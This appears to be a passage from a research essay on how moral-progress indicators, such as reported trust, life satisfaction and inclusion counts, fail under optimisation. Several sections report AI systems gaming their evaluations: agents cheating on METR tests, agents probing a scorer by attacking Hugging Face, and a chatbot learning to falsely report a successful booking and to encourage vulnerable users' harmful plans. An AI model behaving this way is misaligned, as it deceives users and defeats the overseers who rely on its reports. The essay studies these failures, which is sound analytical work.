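Other people usually have a stake in the indicator M too. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose aims differ from the government's exploits the government's use of the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had their own aims from agents whose interest in M comes from the government's incentive.

They connect the former with Campbell's law and give a small model of it. Suppose the government funds the local projects with the highest M, where M is G plus an error X that averages zero. The contractor who proposes the projects cares only about its profit, P. It can estimate X because it knows which neighbourhoods answer surveys cheerfully, and it favours projects for which P multiplied by X is high. These are profitable projects that the survey overrates and loss-making projects that it underrates. Over all possible projects, the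 product has no correlation with profit, but the government's cut-off removes most of the underrated projects and leaves the contractor with profitable ones. The contractor has influenced the government's choice without bribing anyone or tampering with the survey.

Economists call it a cobra effect when the incentive itself creates the agent who games the metric. The name comes from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which left more cobras than before. The reward gives the agent a reason to raise the metric, M, in addition to whatever the agent already wanted. The agent then looks for a cause of M that the regulator had ignored because it had never varied. In the story, that cause was cobra farming, which nobody had a reason to do before the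 reward. Similarly, if the government pays district governors for each point by which trust rises over a year, a governor can let the courts' backlog grow before the first survey and clear it before the second. People in that district get worse treatment than they would have without the bonus.

Less colourful cases are better documented. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how hospitals responded when England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so when surveyed. Gaming a target can also drive out the people who were pursuing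 the goal. In several American states, teachers and principals altered students' test scores, so an honest teacher who took over such a class seemed to have made its scores fall and could lose the job for it.

With moral indicators, the agents could be governments that want a higher international ranking, a polling company that wants the ministry to renew its contract, or an AI developer that wants the top score on a test of moral judgment. If a developer trains an AI system on reported trust, the reward works like the cobra bounty. If training has left the system with some other aim, such as keeping its users engaged, and it then advises on trust policy, it is more like the contractor. Demski and Garrabrant add that nobody has to intend this. A search over a large enough space of strategies will find some adversarial ones and keep them if they score well.

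### Why capability matters

A weak optimizer mostly tries what others have tried. To raise reported trust, it will suggest honest courts and police who come when people call, because those are the known causes of trust and officials know how to pursue them. M is then a fairly good target. A stronger optimizer can find these measures too, but it also finds interventions that act more directly on M, and these tend to be cheaper. Language models followed the same sequence in the overoptimization experiments described earlier, where they improved and then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such declines to superficial features coming to dominate the score. Demski and Garrabrant suggest as a rough rule that the regressional form appears at the lowest optimization power, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms.

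The best-known experimental support comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of different sizes in four simulated settings and compared nine flawed rewards with the true ones. In one setting, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck. As agents got larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell suddenly, so the smaller agents' behaviour gave little warning. It didn't fall in the other four cases, including an Atari game in which larger agents did better on both rewards.

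The argument also assumes, often wrongly, that real improvements are easier to find than shortcuts. A teacher, for example, needs no special ability to alter a test score. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in puzzle games and found that most models used them more often as solving the puzzle honestly got harder. The choice between a shortcut and a real improvement seems to depend on their relative difficulty, and greater capability makes both easier.

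This helps to explain why some results point the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests. Every model still had a gap between its two scores, and longer searches didn't remove it. However, the gap includes honest failures to build a working program as well as deliberate tricks, so it partly reflects the weaker models' difficulty with the tasks themselves.

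Understanding a goal is different from being rewarded for pursuing it. People who doubt the argument from capability often reply that a more capable system will better understand what its users meant, and they are probably right. A system that can predict how judges and survey respondents behave can surely work out that a government asking for more trust doesn't want soldiers on every corner. But if training or selection rewards M, a system that understands G perfectly can also identify exactly where M and G differ. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an imaginary AI whose programmers press a button when they like what it does. Taking control of the button earns more reward than working out what the programmers want.

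Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formally separate how well an AI understands its users' priorities from how far it acts on them. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent has limited effort and an incomplete evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the users' real priorities, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose an AI can work on reported trust, which the government scores, or on just treatment, which it doesn't. Both matter equally, the score gives trust its true weight, and results grow with the square root of effort. The AI then acts as if trust had a weight of 1 and just treatment a weight of 1 − λ, and its effort on each is proportional to the square of the weight. Just treatment gets 20% of the effort if λ is 0.5, and 1% if λ is 0.9. Better understanding wouldn't change these figures,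 because the model already assumes that the AI has the users' priorities right. Raising just treatment's share would take a lower λ or a better evaluation.

The same model also counts against the simplest version of the argument from capability. A more capable AI puts in more effort and divides it in the same proportions, so it does more for just treatment in absolute terms. Wang and Huang conjecture that this stops above some threshold, where an agent gains more by making its work hard to assess than by doing more work. The government can improve matters below the threshold by measuring more things, but above it the agent may weaken the evaluation faster than the government can extend it. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument for the threshold is only partial.

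Experiments with language models also suggest that understanding an evaluator and exploiting it are separate. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a flawed evaluator 8% of the time, while base models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time, which fits the argument from capability. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that scored highest on reasoning about the evaluator, exploited it less often than the other models trained to follow instructions. The paper attributes this to safety training partly suppressing the behaviour. Similarly, when Roth and colleagues told five models not to use shortcuts, all five used them less, though the instruction didn't eliminate the behaviour.

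Whether a model exploits loopholes may depend more on how developers train it than on how capable it is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86% and 88.5% of the tasks and exploited none of the available loopholes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, whose rate was 0.6%. The survey rightly calls this single comparison suggestive and infers no general effect of scale.

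Greater capability removes a protection against gaming, though it doesn't make gaming inevitable. A weak system rewarded for reported trust may improve the courts because it can't find anything else that works, whereas a strong system will improve them only if its training, or the limits on what it can do, steer it toward that route. Moral indicators are a difficult case because the honest route is usually long. If Roth and colleagues' result carries over from puzzles to policy, systems will be most likely to take shortcuts when the reforms needed are slow and difficult.

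### Agents that act on their scorers

Current AI agents already cheat on tests often enough to make their capabilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

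The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts with detected cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model. A lower rate in a later model wouldn't necessarily reassure METR, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The detected cheating rate is itself an indicator, and a developer who trained a model to lower it could succeed without making the model more honest.

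In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is tentative because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

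Both findings come from technical tasks scored by software, in environments where the agents could look for weaknesses, and neither concerns moral indicators. For an AI that advises a government on reported trust, the score would come from interviewers, statisticians and survey respondents. The AI might have no access to any of these people, or it might have access to all of them if it also ran the survey.

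## Reported well-being that rises without better lives

An AI that can influence a national life-satisfaction survey has many ways to raise the score besides clinics and tenancy laws. They are easiest to see by following one answer from the life it describes to the published figure:

a life → a judgment of that life against a standard → a number → a national average

### How a life becomes part of an average

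On the Cantril Ladder, respondents set their own standard, because each decides what the best possible life would be. The Satisfaction with Life Scale also depends on respondents' own standards, but less explicitly. For example, whether people agree with one of its five statements, "so far I have gotten the important things I want in life", depends on what they want as well as on what they have. Affect measures record feelings at several moments in a day, over a whole day or over the past two weeks. They mostly don't require comparison with a standard, but respondents still have to turn a feeling into a number.

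An optimizer can raise reported well-being by improving people's lives, which raises every later step in the chain, or by acting directly on a later step and leaving their lives unchanged.

Reported well-being can rise without better lives if something changes how people feel when they answer. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, point out that random influences on mood, such as the weather, cancel out across many answers. Evans cites research in which the weather hardly affects life satisfaction. But if an AI assistant sends every respondent a cheering message on the morning of the interview, it pushes all their answers in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the effect.

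Reported well-being can also rise because people lower their standard for the best possible life. Suppose a woman rates her life on a ladder from 0, the worst life she can imagine for herself, to 10, the best, and puts herself on rung 6. If an AI adviser persuades her that nobody in her position can realistically hope for more than the life she now places on rung 8, that life becomes her new rung 10, and she will honestly place her own unchanged life between rungs 7 and 8.

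An optimizer can also alter how people use the scale. Each person has some rule for turning a state of mind into an answer, which economists call a reporting function. If a survey app shows respondents that the most common answer in their town is 8, some who would have answered 6 may answer 7, even if they judge their lives exactly as before. Under pressure, respondents instead give answers they know are untrue. For example, someone who receives the questionnaire from the office that pays their disability benefit may round up to be safe.

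The last step is choosing whose answers to include. Suppose the national average is 7.0, a very unhappy tenth of the population averages 4, and everyone is at first equally likely to respond. If a new survey procedure halves the response rate among the unhappy tenth, the average rises to about 7.16, though nobody's life has changed.

### Adaptive preferences

Lowering the standard is the hardest of these to condemn, because people do it to themselves all the time. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts this process with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less. He uses the idea to argue against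 utilitarianism, because if injustice has already shaped people's wants, it is unclear why satisfying those wants should be the test of a just society.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the argument to poverty and the subordination of women. Sen observes that people deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and keep their desires modest, so a measure based on satisfaction will understate how badly off they are. Nussbaum describes women in a poor district of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently did not see this as something to protest. After they learned from a government programme what they were entitled to, they became more discontented and began to demand water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

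On most conceptions of moral progress, that programme was an improvement even before the water arrived, but a satisfaction score would probably have fallen. An AI that maximized the score would have learned to avoid such programmes, and it could have done so without lying, by ranking them below others.

One serious objection is that someone who loses the use of her legs and finds new things to care about has also adapted, yet few people would call her later contentment false. Telling contented people that they are mistaken about their own lives is also paternalistic, and a hedonist can add that resigned happiness is still happiness. Elster's distinction helps with the first objection, since the woman may have changed her aims knowingly. Whether anyone could have removed the obstacle also seems relevant. Helping a patient accept an incurable condition is good care, but a damp flat can be repaired,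 and helping a tenant accept it mainly saves the landlord money. Yet the two conversations may be almost identical and may raise reported well-being by about the same amount.

The hedonist's point is harder to answer, but it supports measuring feelings rather than using the ladder. The woman who moved up from rung 6 changed her idea of what was possible, and she may not feel any better day to day. But switching to measures of feeling wouldn't settle the matter, because Evans reports that feelings may adapt to circumstances more than judgments of life satisfaction do.

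People don't adapt to everything. Evans cites a study of 54,000 Germans in which poverty lowered life satisfaction, with little evidence that people adapted while they remained poor. In *Political economy of happiness* (2013), Frey and Gallus similarly report that men's satisfaction drops sharply when they lose a job and tends to stay down until they find another, though women often recover sooner. These findings count against the view that satisfaction scores merely record resignation. They also mean a government can raise its score honestly by reducing poverty and unemployment.

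But the Germans in that study adapted without anyone regularly encouraging them to value a simple life. An AI assistant could encourage millions of people to do so, and it would have an incentive to if its reward depended on their later satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example of an assistant that learns that soothing a user's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well.

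### Whether the numbers support an average

Suppose 100 people say whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and a survey office scores these answers 1, 2 and 3. A new policy moves ten people from "not too happy" up to "pretty happy" and eight people from "very happy" down to "pretty happy". The total score rises by 2, so the office reports an improvement. But the scores treat the two steps between answers as equal, and the survey only establishes the order of the answers. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is one and a half times as large as the step below it, the eight losses outweigh the ten gains, and average happiness has fallen.

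Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018) shows how general this problem is. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, a survey with three possible answers can establish that group A is happier on average than group B only under extreme conditions. One is that nobody in A chooses the lowest answer and nobody in B chooses the highest. None of the data Bond and Lang examined met the conditions.

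Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that happiness is normally distributed in each group. Bond and Lang reply that this settles the ranking only if the groups' variances are exactly equal. An equally legitimate scale that stretches the upper end gives a group a mean of exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), where μ and σ² are its mean and variance on the normal scale and c sets the amount of stretching. Suppose a country's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while its variance falls from 1.2 to 1. People have become happier on the normal scale. On the stretched scale, the two years are equal when c is 1, and the later year is worse when c is higher. At c = 1.29, happiness in the later year would be about as skewed as incomes are in the United States, so that much stretching is not unreasonable.

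They apply this test to nine well-known findings and conclude that none is immune. One is the Easterlin paradox, in which Americans' incomes rose over several decades but their reported happiness didn't. Their answers also became less spread out over that period. If the lower end of the scale conceals large differences in misery, having fewer very unhappy people raises average happiness by more. Stretching that end of the scale enough makes the paradox disappear, though it takes much more stretching to make the positive relation between income and happiness statistically significant.

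The comparisons also assume that different people translate their happiness into survey answers in the same way. When a survey offers only three answers, its data can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Bond and Lang rejected the assumption every time the data allowed them to test it.

Stretching a well-being scale unevenly can reverse a result, but not every way of stretching it is equally believable. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues for asking how close the scales are to having equal steps, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that results reverse only if respondents use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it approximately evenly.

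*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) is the most thorough reply. It reports new experiments on how people use response scales and recalculates the results of more than 80 published papers. It measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could take, so 0 means all the gaps are equal and 1 means one gap takes up the whole scale. In the experiments, departures from equal gaps were small and extreme ones were rare. Allowing for plausible unevenness could reverse the sign of about 25% of the well-being results, compared with about 60% if any scale that preserved the order of the answers was allowed. Nearly all of the most statistically secure results kept their sign.

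So Bond and Lang are right about what the answers prove, but most of the field's findings about direction are probably sound. Findings that rest on small net changes are less secure. For example, the policy that moved ten people up and eight down stops looking like an improvement at an unevenness of only 0.11.

An optimizer also needs the size of an effect, not just its direction. To divide a budget between creating jobs and raising incomes, an AI has to know how many points of satisfaction each would bring. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income varies substantially even when the steps on the satisfaction scale are only mildly uneven. A researcher can report simply that both matter, but the AI has to choose a ratio, and a mistaken one will send money to the wrong programme year after year.

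Kaiser and Lepinteur's reassurance also concerns people whose use of the scale nobody was trying to influence. They set aside the separate question of whether a person's 6 means the same this year as last year, which is what matters once an AI can benefit from changing what a 6 means to that person.

A perfectly even scale may still give the wrong weight to different parts of life. Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* (2019) argues that single-question measures of well-being seem to undervalue income and consumption relative to what people want. A government that maximized the answers to such a question would therefore tend to neglect both, much as the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model neglects the attributes omitted from its objective.

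### Governments that need the score to rise

Frey and Gallus argue that once a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, the index stops reflecting how happy people are, even if it was accurate before. One of the two sources of distortion they name is that citizens can answer strategically. A left-wing voter can punish a right-wing government by claiming to be less happy than she is, while the government's supporters can claim to be happier than they are. They can do this without penalty because nobody can check how happy they are. The direction of the error is unpredictable because it depends on how many people on each side misreport and by how much.

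The other distortion comes from the government itself. *Political economy of happiness* lists ways a government could raise reported happiness, from honest to fraudulent. The honest ones are reducing unemployment and inflation, improving education, and ending subsidies for commuting, because commuting makes people unhappy. Others are dubious but familiar from other official statistics. The government can hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, and ask about happiness before politics, because asking about politics first lowers reported happiness. It can exclude prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill, and send reminders only to non-respondents who are likely to be content. It can discard very low answers as insincere, or announce that a more flattering index is scientifically superior. Finally, it can commit outright fraud, such as inventing happy respondents.

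The evidence that governments would do this is indirect. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is little research on how much governments manipulate data, and they rely on cases such as Argentina, where official inflation was 9.7% when the true rate was reportedly close to 24%. They also don't measure how often people answer surveys strategically. Most respondents may not care enough to lie to an interviewer about their lives to help a political party. Still, economists could dispute the Argentine figure by collecting prices themselves, but researchers have nothing outside the survey to check a false report of feelings against.

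Some of these methods used to require knowledge that a statistics office didn't have. To send reminders only to contented people, officials must guess who is contented, and in 2013 they could do little better than guess by neighbourhood. An AI with access to administrative records could guess for each household. The bias would arise even without an instruction to cheat if the ministry asked the AI to schedule reminders to maximize the expected index, or simply kept whichever schedule had coincided with the best result.

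### Evans's exceptions under search

Evans considers two cases in which average welfare might rise without moral progress. One is the 1% objection, in which only the most advantaged people gain, perhaps at the expense of the least advantaged. He answers that this is "very unlikely", mainly because the same resources do less for people who already have a lot. It is hard to raise a large population's average welfare by helping only the people near the top. He also relies on his earlier point that welfare usually rises through better institutions.

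The scale's upper limit of 10 strengthens his case. Someone at 9 can rise by only one point, while someone at 3 can rise by up to seven, so an AI that maximizes the average has some reason to help the worst off.

Diminishing returns protect the worst off less well when a burden on a few people brings small gains to many. Suppose a city closes a hostel for 100 homeless people, and each of them loses 3 points. If 10,000 neighbours each gain a twentieth of a point because the street is quieter, the total gain is 500 points against a loss of 300, and the average rises by about 0.02 points. A utilitarian who trusts the scale might defend the closure, but most of the other theories Evans hopes to bring together would not justify it.

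"Very unlikely" also describes how often such cases have occurred among the policies governments have tried. Suppose one policy in a thousand would raise the average by harming a minority. A ministry that drafts 20 policies by hand has about a 2% chance of including one. An AI that drafts 10,000 will include about ten. Whether one of them ranks first depends on how it scores against policies that harm no minority, and a plan that saves money by abandoning people who are expensive to help has an advantage. Evans's claim could therefore be accurate about past policies and still give a poor estimate of what the top-ranked plan will be like.

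In Evans's other case, a drug raises people's well-being scores. He doubts that such a drug is near, and notes that drug users are currently less happy than average. He prefers measures that include education and health, which would be hard to improve with a drug. If a drug did make people happier, he expects that they would also become kinder, more trusting and less inclined to violate rights, so the case might not be a counterexample. Forcing it on people would be wrong, but he never claimed that every method of raising welfare is permissible. And if the correlation did fail, we could mark the case as an exception.

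The reply about broader measures is the best of these, because an optimizer then has to improve several things that don't all respond to the same trick. The expectation that drugged people would be kinder is weaker. The experiments that support it raised happiness by ordinary means, and people whose contentment doesn't depend on how anyone is treated may have less reason to object to mistreatment. Marking exceptions afterwards works for a historian, but a planner who acts on the score will already have put the drug into use.

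Frey and Gallus think the pill is less outlandish than it sounds, since many people already take alcohol, coffee or Ritalin to feel better. A conversational system that is soothing, always available and rewarded for its users' satisfaction could also have some of the same effect.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize what it called meaningful social interactions. Gizmodo, which published some of the company's internal documents about ranking, writes that Facebook presented the change as putting users' "happiness and health" first. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said, citing research, that stronger relationships improve well-being and that using social media to connect with people correlates with long-term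 measures of well-being.

Facebook's ranking system couldn't measure whether relationships were growing stronger, so Facebook had it use points for interactions. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reports that likes, comments and replies to event invitations earned different numbers of points, adjusted for how the people involved were connected. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that emoji reactions, which included the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, on the reasoning that they showed a greater emotional impression.

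The points system rewards friends' comments on each other's photographs, but it also rewards strangers' arguments about immigration, which are easier to produce in quantity. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained memos in which Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news. They found that the heavy weight on reshared posts amplified angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The parties reacted to the points system much as Manheim and Garrabrant's contractor reacts to the government's cut-off.

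Facebook also had a commercial motive and has defended the change, which complicates using this case as an example of a well-being target gone wrong. Metz describes internal documents showing that users had been liking, commenting and resharing less during 2017, and that the company wanted to reverse this quickly. If engagement was the real goal, the points system may have worked as intended. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports the company's position that its goal was to improve people's experience.

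The memos also describe the posts that people saw, but they don't compare users' well-being before and after the change. They show that the measure drifted away from the friendly contact that justified it, but not how much unhappier anyone became. Activity on the site was an indirect measure of how people's lives were going, based on a correlation that researchers had observed before the site began awarding points for interaction.

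### Training on users' approval

The connection between approval and reward is more direct in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a language model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's conversations in each round of training.

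The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. At the start it gave mostly sensible advice. In one setting, users described a problem, such as the temptation to take drugs again, and rewarded replies that supported what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

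Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and gave bad advice low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

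Averages can hide this harm. If 2% of users are vulnerable and bad advice lowers their real well-being by three points on a ten-point scale, the average over all users falls by only 0.06 points. The reported average doesn't fall even that much, because the harmed users are the ones giving the thumbs-up.

The obvious remedies were unreliable. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it taught the chatbot to stop lying and to discourage people from travelling at all, for instance by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and when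 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, so we can't infer from the results how many real people would reward such advice. They concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by 2026 standards. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users be vulnerable, which is easy to believe.

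The users were also rating a reply as soon as they received it, rather than rating their lives. A developer could instead reward a chatbot for how its users say they are doing six months later, when the consequences of bad advice have had time to appear. That would remove the easiest way to cheat, since someone who has relapsed will probably report it. It would also give the chatbot six months to lower the user's expectations. When Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show whether manipulation got worse, though they expect that it would get worse with better methods.

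OpenAI saw a milder effect in a real product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had found that the updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Test results before release had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results.

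The case shows that user approval can have this effect outside a simulation, with a large model and a developer who wasn't trying to produce it. It doesn't isolate the effect as the simulations do, because the rating was only one signal among several and OpenAI changed more than one thing in that update. People noticed because the flattery was crude and reached everybody. If it had reached only the 2% of users who welcomed it most, there would have been far fewer complaints.

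### AI systems' reports of their own welfare

Some developers now ask their models how they are doing. Since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has included welfare assessments in the system cards it publishes with new models. These assessments draw partly on what a model says about its own preferences and states. The company says it is deeply uncertain whether its models have any welfare.

The chain that begins with a person's life gives little guidance about language models, because nobody knows whether a model has a life that can go well or badly, or whether its answers describe one. We do know that training shapes those answers. If a developer rewards replies that express contentment, the trained model will express contentment, whether or not anything in it corresponds to the word. The developer could similarly train it to complain or to deny having any inner life. A government would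 have to bribe or frighten its citizens individually to get the same control over their answers.

A developer can change a model's answers about its own welfare without meaning to. Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying to a user, though training had never scored such reasoning. When the chatbot gave harmful advice, its reasoning almost always justified the advice as being for the user's own good. Rewarding what the model told users had also changed how it explained itself. Similarly, rewarding a cheerful tone with customers may lead a model to give cheerful answers about its own welfare.

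Developers could compare a model's reports with its choices, for example by checking whether it avoids the tasks it claims to dislike when it is free to refuse them. Agreement between the two would be better evidence than the reports alone, but training shapes the choices too. If a developer released whichever version of a model reported the highest welfare, it would be selecting for a way of talking about welfare, and it would have no independent information about the model's life to compare with the score.

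## Inclusion counts and symbolic moral standing

Life-satisfaction surveys cover only those whose answers someone chooses to collect. They exclude animals such as hens, and a government that wants a higher average can also leave out prisoners and immigrants. Inclusion counts concern the prior question of whose interests a society treats as mattering. Examples include the number of groups a law protects, seats women or minorities hold, species an animal welfare statute covers, and rivers with legal personhood.

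### Why a wider circle is evidence of progress

According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Singer's book on the expanding circle proposed that moral progress consists mainly in recognising more beings as worthy of moral consideration. Singer thinks reasoning drives this expansion, because people who set aside custom and group loyalty can find no reason to care less about an outsider's pain.

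Buchanan and Powell put more weight on social conditions. They argue against what they call evo-conservatism, the view that evolution tied human concern too firmly to one's own group for that concern to widen indefinitely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that inclusive attitudes can develop where people are reasonably comfortable and secure and have learned from their culture to take other people's perspectives. Their best evidence is the "Two Great Expansions", of human rights to all humans and of moral consideration to animals.

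On either explanation, the recognition of a new group used to be good evidence that something else had changed, because campaigners had to persuade many people or defeat powerful opponents before a legislature would name the group. An AI can now draft twenty recognition clauses in an afternoon. If a government passes them to raise its inclusion score, the count goes up by twenty although nobody has reasoned better or come to care about anyone new.

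A count is also a reliable indicator of progress only if the moral circle should never shrink. Buchanan and Powell's list of types of moral progress includes better understandings of moral standing, and a better understanding can remove members from the circle as well as add them. If a society stops treating a stone idol as a being with interests, its count falls even though its understanding has improved.

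### What effective standing requires

Suppose a country extends its labour law to live-in domestic workers. The change will protect them only if they have several things besides a mention in the statute.

| Part of standing | What the domestic workers need |
|---|---|
| Recognition | A law that names them as workers whose interests count |
| Enforceable claims | A minimum wage and rest days that employers owe them |
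| Someone able to bring the claims | A union, or workers who can complain without losing their visas |
| Remedies | A tribunal that can order back pay |
| Resources | Money for inspectors, interpreters and lawyers |
| Influence on decisions | A say when the government sets the wage |

These parts depend on one another. A right to back pay does little for a worker whose employer can have her deported for claiming it. But an inclusion count usually covers only recognition, because anyone can check that by reading the statute, while checking the other parts requires visits to workplaces and tribunals.

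In a hypothetical example, a government has a budget of 20 and asks an AI to include as many neglected groups as it can. Nominal recognition costs 1 per group, and effective standing costs 10. The AI could give two groups effective standing, but it recognises twenty groups and protects none of them because that raises the count by twenty instead of two. Extra credit for effective standing wouldn't change this unless a protected group earned more than ten times as many points as a recognised one.

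Scoring all six parts separately helps less than one might expect. Suppose six groups are waiting, the budget is 20, and each part earns a point. Recognition, a spokesperson and a place at consultations cost 1 each, enforceable claims and remedies cost 2 each, and resources cost 3. The AI gets the most points, 19, by buying the three cheapest parts for all six groups and enforceable claims for one of them, but this leaves no group able to win a case. Fully protecting two groups would also use the whole budget but earn only 12 points. The government would do better to count a group only when it has all six parts, though the AI would still have a reason to look for the cheapest thing that passes for each part.

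If raters reward a language model for recognising overlooked groups, it can likewise add a sentence about animals and future generations to every policy memo without changing its recommendation. A better test is whether the recommendation would change if the policy harmed those groups more.

### Seats and tokens

People who hold seats can speak and vote, so counting seats looks more demanding than counting names in a statute, but seat holders may still have little influence. Kanter explained why in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), drawing on her study of a large corporation that was starting to admit women to management. She called the members of a small minority in a lopsided group, up to roughly 15%, "tokens". Tokens attract a disproportionate share of attention, which puts them under pressure to perform. The majority exaggerates its differences from them, closes ranks,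 and traps them in stereotyped roles, such as the mother or the "iron maiden".

Tokenism can also mean deliberately including a few people to meet a target. *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (Zimmer, 1988) cites research on schools and businesses in the American South that admitted a few black people in the hope of satisfying federal desegregation orders.

Kanter expected women's treatment to improve as their share of a group rose. If so, a seat count would be an unusually good target, because raising it would eventually produce the influence that the first few seats lacked. Zimmer doubts Kanter's prediction. Kanter had observed one company and hadn't compared groups with different proportions of women, and later tests gave mixed results. A 1982 study by Scott South and colleagues found that token women had no less contact with male colleagues and supervisors than other women in the same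 organisation. Among schoolteachers, tokens suffered only when people of lower status joined a higher-status group. A 1987 study found that women academics were promoted more successfully in the male-dominated hard sciences than in fields with more women. The first study in *Tokens in the Tower*, a later test in universities, found that proportions affected only one of the outcomes it measured.

Zimmer concludes that sexism matters more than rarity, and that adding women without confronting sexism could make their position worse. Other tests, including a comparison of two law schools, gave some support to Kanter's view that numbers matter. But an AI that maximized seats couldn't count on them bringing influence.

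### Gender reforms that autocrats adopt for credit

Governments have tried to raise inclusion numbers for decades without AI. In *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights*, Bjarnegård and Zetterberg (2022) use the term "autocratic genderwashing" for autocrats taking credit for gender equality to draw attention away from things like election fraud and human rights abuses. They count 51 countries with undemocratic leaders among the 75 that have adopted gender quotas for parliament by law.

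Rwanda's parliament has the world's highest share of women. Women took 49 of the 80 seats in its lower house after the 2018 election, and President Paul Kagame has received two awards for promoting gender equality. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, has classed the country as "not free" throughout his rule.

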